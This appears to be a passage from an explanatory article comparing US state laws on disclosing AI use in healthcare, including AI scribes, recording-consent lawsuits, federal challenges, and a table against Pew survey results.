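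Utah's law covers only AI that holds a conversation. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines generative AI as software that simulates human conversation and produces unscripted responses "with limited or no human oversight". This definition leaves out AI scribes, scan software and message drafts that a doctor checks.

Utah has stricter rules for occupations that require a state license or certification, including doctors and nurses. They must "prominently disclose" when a patient is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk way, such as when it collects health data or gives medical advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. The disclosure must come at the start of a spoken conversation and in writing before a written one. Other businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions only have to disclose it if the customer clearly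 asks whether they are talking to a person. A clinic can also comply by having its software identify itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

Utah can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the business to give up money it made by breaking the law. If Joan lived there and an AI agent asked about her cough before passing her to a nurse, she should hear at the start that it was AI. The law would not require any further disclosure once she was in the exam room.

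### The laws of 2026

Most of the new laws on clinical care deal with recorded visits. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) requires licensed healthcare professionals to "verbally disclose the use of any recording device, software, or service" before they record an appointment that AI will transcribe, so a poster is not enough. But the disclosure is about the recording, so a doctor who says "I'm recording this to help with my notes" might satisfy the law without mentioning AI.

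The stronger version first filed with the Louisiana Legislature would have required the patient's spoken consent and let her opt out, but lawmakers removed both provisions. The Louisiana Legislature's web page for the bill, *HB475* (2026), still describes it as a law on consent. The law took effect in August. Licensing boards can discipline professionals who break it, but those professionals are immune from civil liability unless they acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct.

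Rhode Island's law, which took effect in June, is even shorter. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes its main section, under which providers who use AI to document visits "shall notify patients" and check the notes for accuracy afterwards. The section doesn't prescribe any wording or cover other uses of AI, such as reading X-rays.

Its Senate sponsor, Pamela Lauria, a nurse practitioner, says in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients have "the option to opt-out if they are not comfortable". The section contains no such right. A patient who knows about the scribe can object to it, but the section doesn't stop the doctor from refusing to go ahead without it, as the Australian doctor did.

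Maine and Colorado went further, but only for mental health care. Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. According to Manatt Health, a professional who uses AI to record or transcribe a therapy session must first explain in writing what the AI is for and how the data will be stored, kept, used for training and deleted. The professional must then get the client's consent. Details like these seem to have made patients at NYU less willing to agree.

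Colorado's therapy law, *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), defines consent more carefully than the other laws described here. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that it will be used and why, and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count, so a line in the check-in forms isn't enough. The client can withdraw later, and the therapist can't deny her care for refusing or withdrawing consent.

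The therapist needs to ask only once, unless the purpose or manner of use changes materially. If a client agreed to AI transcription and the therapist later wanted the same software to analyze the sessions for signs of depression, the therapist would probably have to ask again.

Patients in ordinary medical care gained much less from Colorado's main AI law. The state's 2024 act would have imposed broad duties on people who build or use high-risk AI. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still lists healthcare among the areas it covers, where automated tools "materially influence a consequential decision". However, Manatt Health explains that it exempts medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration and most organisations covered by HIPAA, which include nearly all hospitals and most doctors' offices. The HIPAA exemption doesn't apply to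 decisions about employment or a patient's eligibility for financial help. Joan's clinic in Denver would therefore have no duty under this law to tell her about AI on her X-ray. Where the law does require a general notice to consumers, a prominent post on a public website is usually enough.

### Federal challenges to state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. By July 2026 the department had acted against only one, according to Manatt Health. In April it backed a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that the act's rules on discrimination by algorithms would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A federal court halted enforcement of the act while the case went on, and Colorado replaced it in May. The department had not challenged the requirements to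 tell patients about AI use in Texas, California, Utah, Maine, Louisiana or Rhode Island.

Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado. The president's order cited the 2024 act as an example of an onerous law, and the legislature narrowed the act within weeks of the Justice Department joining the case. But the governor had already asked for changes when signing the act, so the state might have narrowed it anyway.

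Congress could override state laws more directly. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It left states free to regulate how people use AI, so they could still have required clinicians to tell patients about an AI scribe.

Texas has prepared for a broader federal ban. In his signing statement for HB 149, which appears with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), the governor instructed state agencies to do what is necessary to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibits states from enforcing AI rules. Texas could then stop enforcing its disclosure rule without repealing it.

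### Lawsuits over recordings

Patients suing over AI scribes have mostly relied on older wiretapping and privacy laws. Federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation, who can be the doctor, agrees to it. Some states, including California and Pennsylvania, require all-party consent, meaning everyone in a private conversation must agree before it is recorded.

These laws give patients something that the AI statutes mostly don't, which is a way to sue. California allows a person whose private conversation was recorded illegally to claim $5,000 per violation without proving any financial loss. For a clinic that recorded 1,000 visits illegally, this could mean:

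1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million

A health system can record that many visits in a day, so a Californian clinic that records without asking still faces considerable legal risk, even though AB 3030 doesn't mention scribes.

In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, which began in November 2025, a patient alleged that the San Diego health system had used an AI scribe to record an appointment without permission, and that the medical note falsely stated that the doctor had explained the recording and the patient had agreed. Clinics usually rely on such notes to prove consent. If the allegation is true, the note would be evidence against the clinic, and a jury might doubt other notes containing the same sentence.

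Plaintiffs filed another case in April 2026 over recordings at Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also in California. Other cases involve Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania and Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, so none of these filings establishes that a health system broke the law.

The later suits challenge incomplete disclosure as well as nondisclosure. Suppose Joan's doctor asks, "Is it OK if I use something to help with my notes?" and Joan says yes. She may not have agreed to be recorded, or to have an outside company receive the recording. The doctor could answer that the phone was in view on the desk and that patients don't need an explanation of cloud storage. Whether her yes was enough would depend on what a court thinks she had to know to agree.

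The company's role can matter separately. If the scribe works only as the doctor's tape recorder, Joan is talking only to her doctor, but a company that can use the conversation for its own purposes, such as improving its product, looks more like a third person listening in. Judges applying California's privacy law to other kinds of recording software have disagreed about where to draw this line. A clinic has a better defence if its contract forbids the company to use the recordings for itself, though Joan probably wouldn't know what the contract says.

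A patient's legal options also depend on the state. Pennsylvania requires everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording, so a patient who never agreed can rely on that rule to seek damages. Ohio requires only one person's consent, so a patient there usually needs a further argument. The patient could invoke the exception in federal law for recordings made to commit a crime or another legal wrong, or claim that the clinic misused confidential medical information.

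Such a case depends on the secret recording of a conversation, so winning it would not establish a general right to be told when AI is used. A hospital would face much the same claims if it secretly recorded patients for human typists, but not if it secretly used AI to analyze their scans.

### One visit in three states

Suppose Joan's doctor uses an AI scribe that only drafts notes, and a radiologist uses software that marks possible findings on her X-ray. Generative AI then drafts a message about her results, and her doctor reads and approves the message. Everyone involved does only what the law requires.

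In Texas, the clinic has to tell Joan about AI by the day her care begins, since HB 149 is better read as covering all three tools. One plain statement that the clinic uses AI in her care might be enough for all three. SB 1188 also requires the radiologist to disclose the X-ray software, because the software is used for diagnosis. The doctor can record the visit without Joan's permission, since Texas requires consent from only one person in the conversation. So Joan learns that AI is involved, and perhaps that it helped read her X-ray, but nobody has to ask her permission to use any of the tools.

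In California, the doctor must get Joan's agreement before recording the visit. No law described here requires anyone to tell her about the X-ray software, because its results go only to the radiologist. The message needs no label, because her doctor read it. Joan could therefore go through the visit knowing only that her doctor recorded it. If the clinic had sent the message without a review, it would have had to begin with a statement that AI generated it and include instructions for reaching a person.

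The clinic may not have to tell Joan anything about the three tools if her state has no AI disclosure law and requires only one person's consent for a recording. The general duty of informed consent still applies, so her doctor might have to mention AI if it were material to a decision about treatment. A program that types notes is unlikely to be material, but software that was the main reason for recommending a biopsy might be.

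Joan's visit is the same in all three states, but she would be asked a question in California, handed a notice in Texas and perhaps told nothing in the third state. If Pew then asked whether a provider had ever used AI in her care, she would probably say yes in Texas, if she had read the notice. In California, her answer would depend on whether she guessed that AI was turning the recording into a note.

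### The laws and Pew's six tasks

This table compares the public's wishes with the duties in four states, assuming that a clinician checks the AI's work:

| Use of AI | Want to be told (Pew) | Texas | California | Louisiana and Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze medical scans | 81% | Yes | No | No |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | Yes | No | No |
| Explain lab results | 80% | Yes, on the broad reading of HB 149 | No | No |
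| Take notes | 72% | Yes, on the broad reading | Only consent to the recording | Yes, though in Louisiana perhaps only about the recording |
| Order refills | 64% | Probably, on the broad reading | No | No |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | Unclear | No | No |

The entries for Louisiana and Rhode Island cover only their 2026 laws on documenting visits. The table omits Utah's law because it applies only when a patient converses with AI that has little or no human oversight.

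Scans and diagnosis are at the top of Pew's list, but of these four states only Texas clearly requires doctors to disclose using AI for them. Louisiana and Rhode Island chose note-taking, which is fourth. One reason may be that recording is easy to legislate about, because lawmakers can require doctors to tell patients before it starts, and the idea that people should know when they are being recorded is already familiar. Data Protection Report also calls Rhode Island's subject uncontroversial, and a bill that made hospitals disclose every diagnostic tool would probably meet more opposition.

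California's law is in line with public opinion in leaving out scheduling, the use that the fewest people want to be told about, although 56% still want to know. Its exception for reviewed messages is harder to judge. Eighty percent of adults want to be told when AI explains their lab results, but Pew didn't specify whether a doctor had checked the explanation. Some of the 80% might accept California's rule if they trusted the review, but others want to know whether AI wrote the message even if a doctor read it carefully.

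None of the general laws in the table gives patients the right to refuse AI and still receive care, although 63% of Americans want more say over its use. The clearest such right is in Colorado's therapy law, which lets clients refuse AI transcription and keep their therapist. That law doesn't cover a family doctor's use of an AI scribe.
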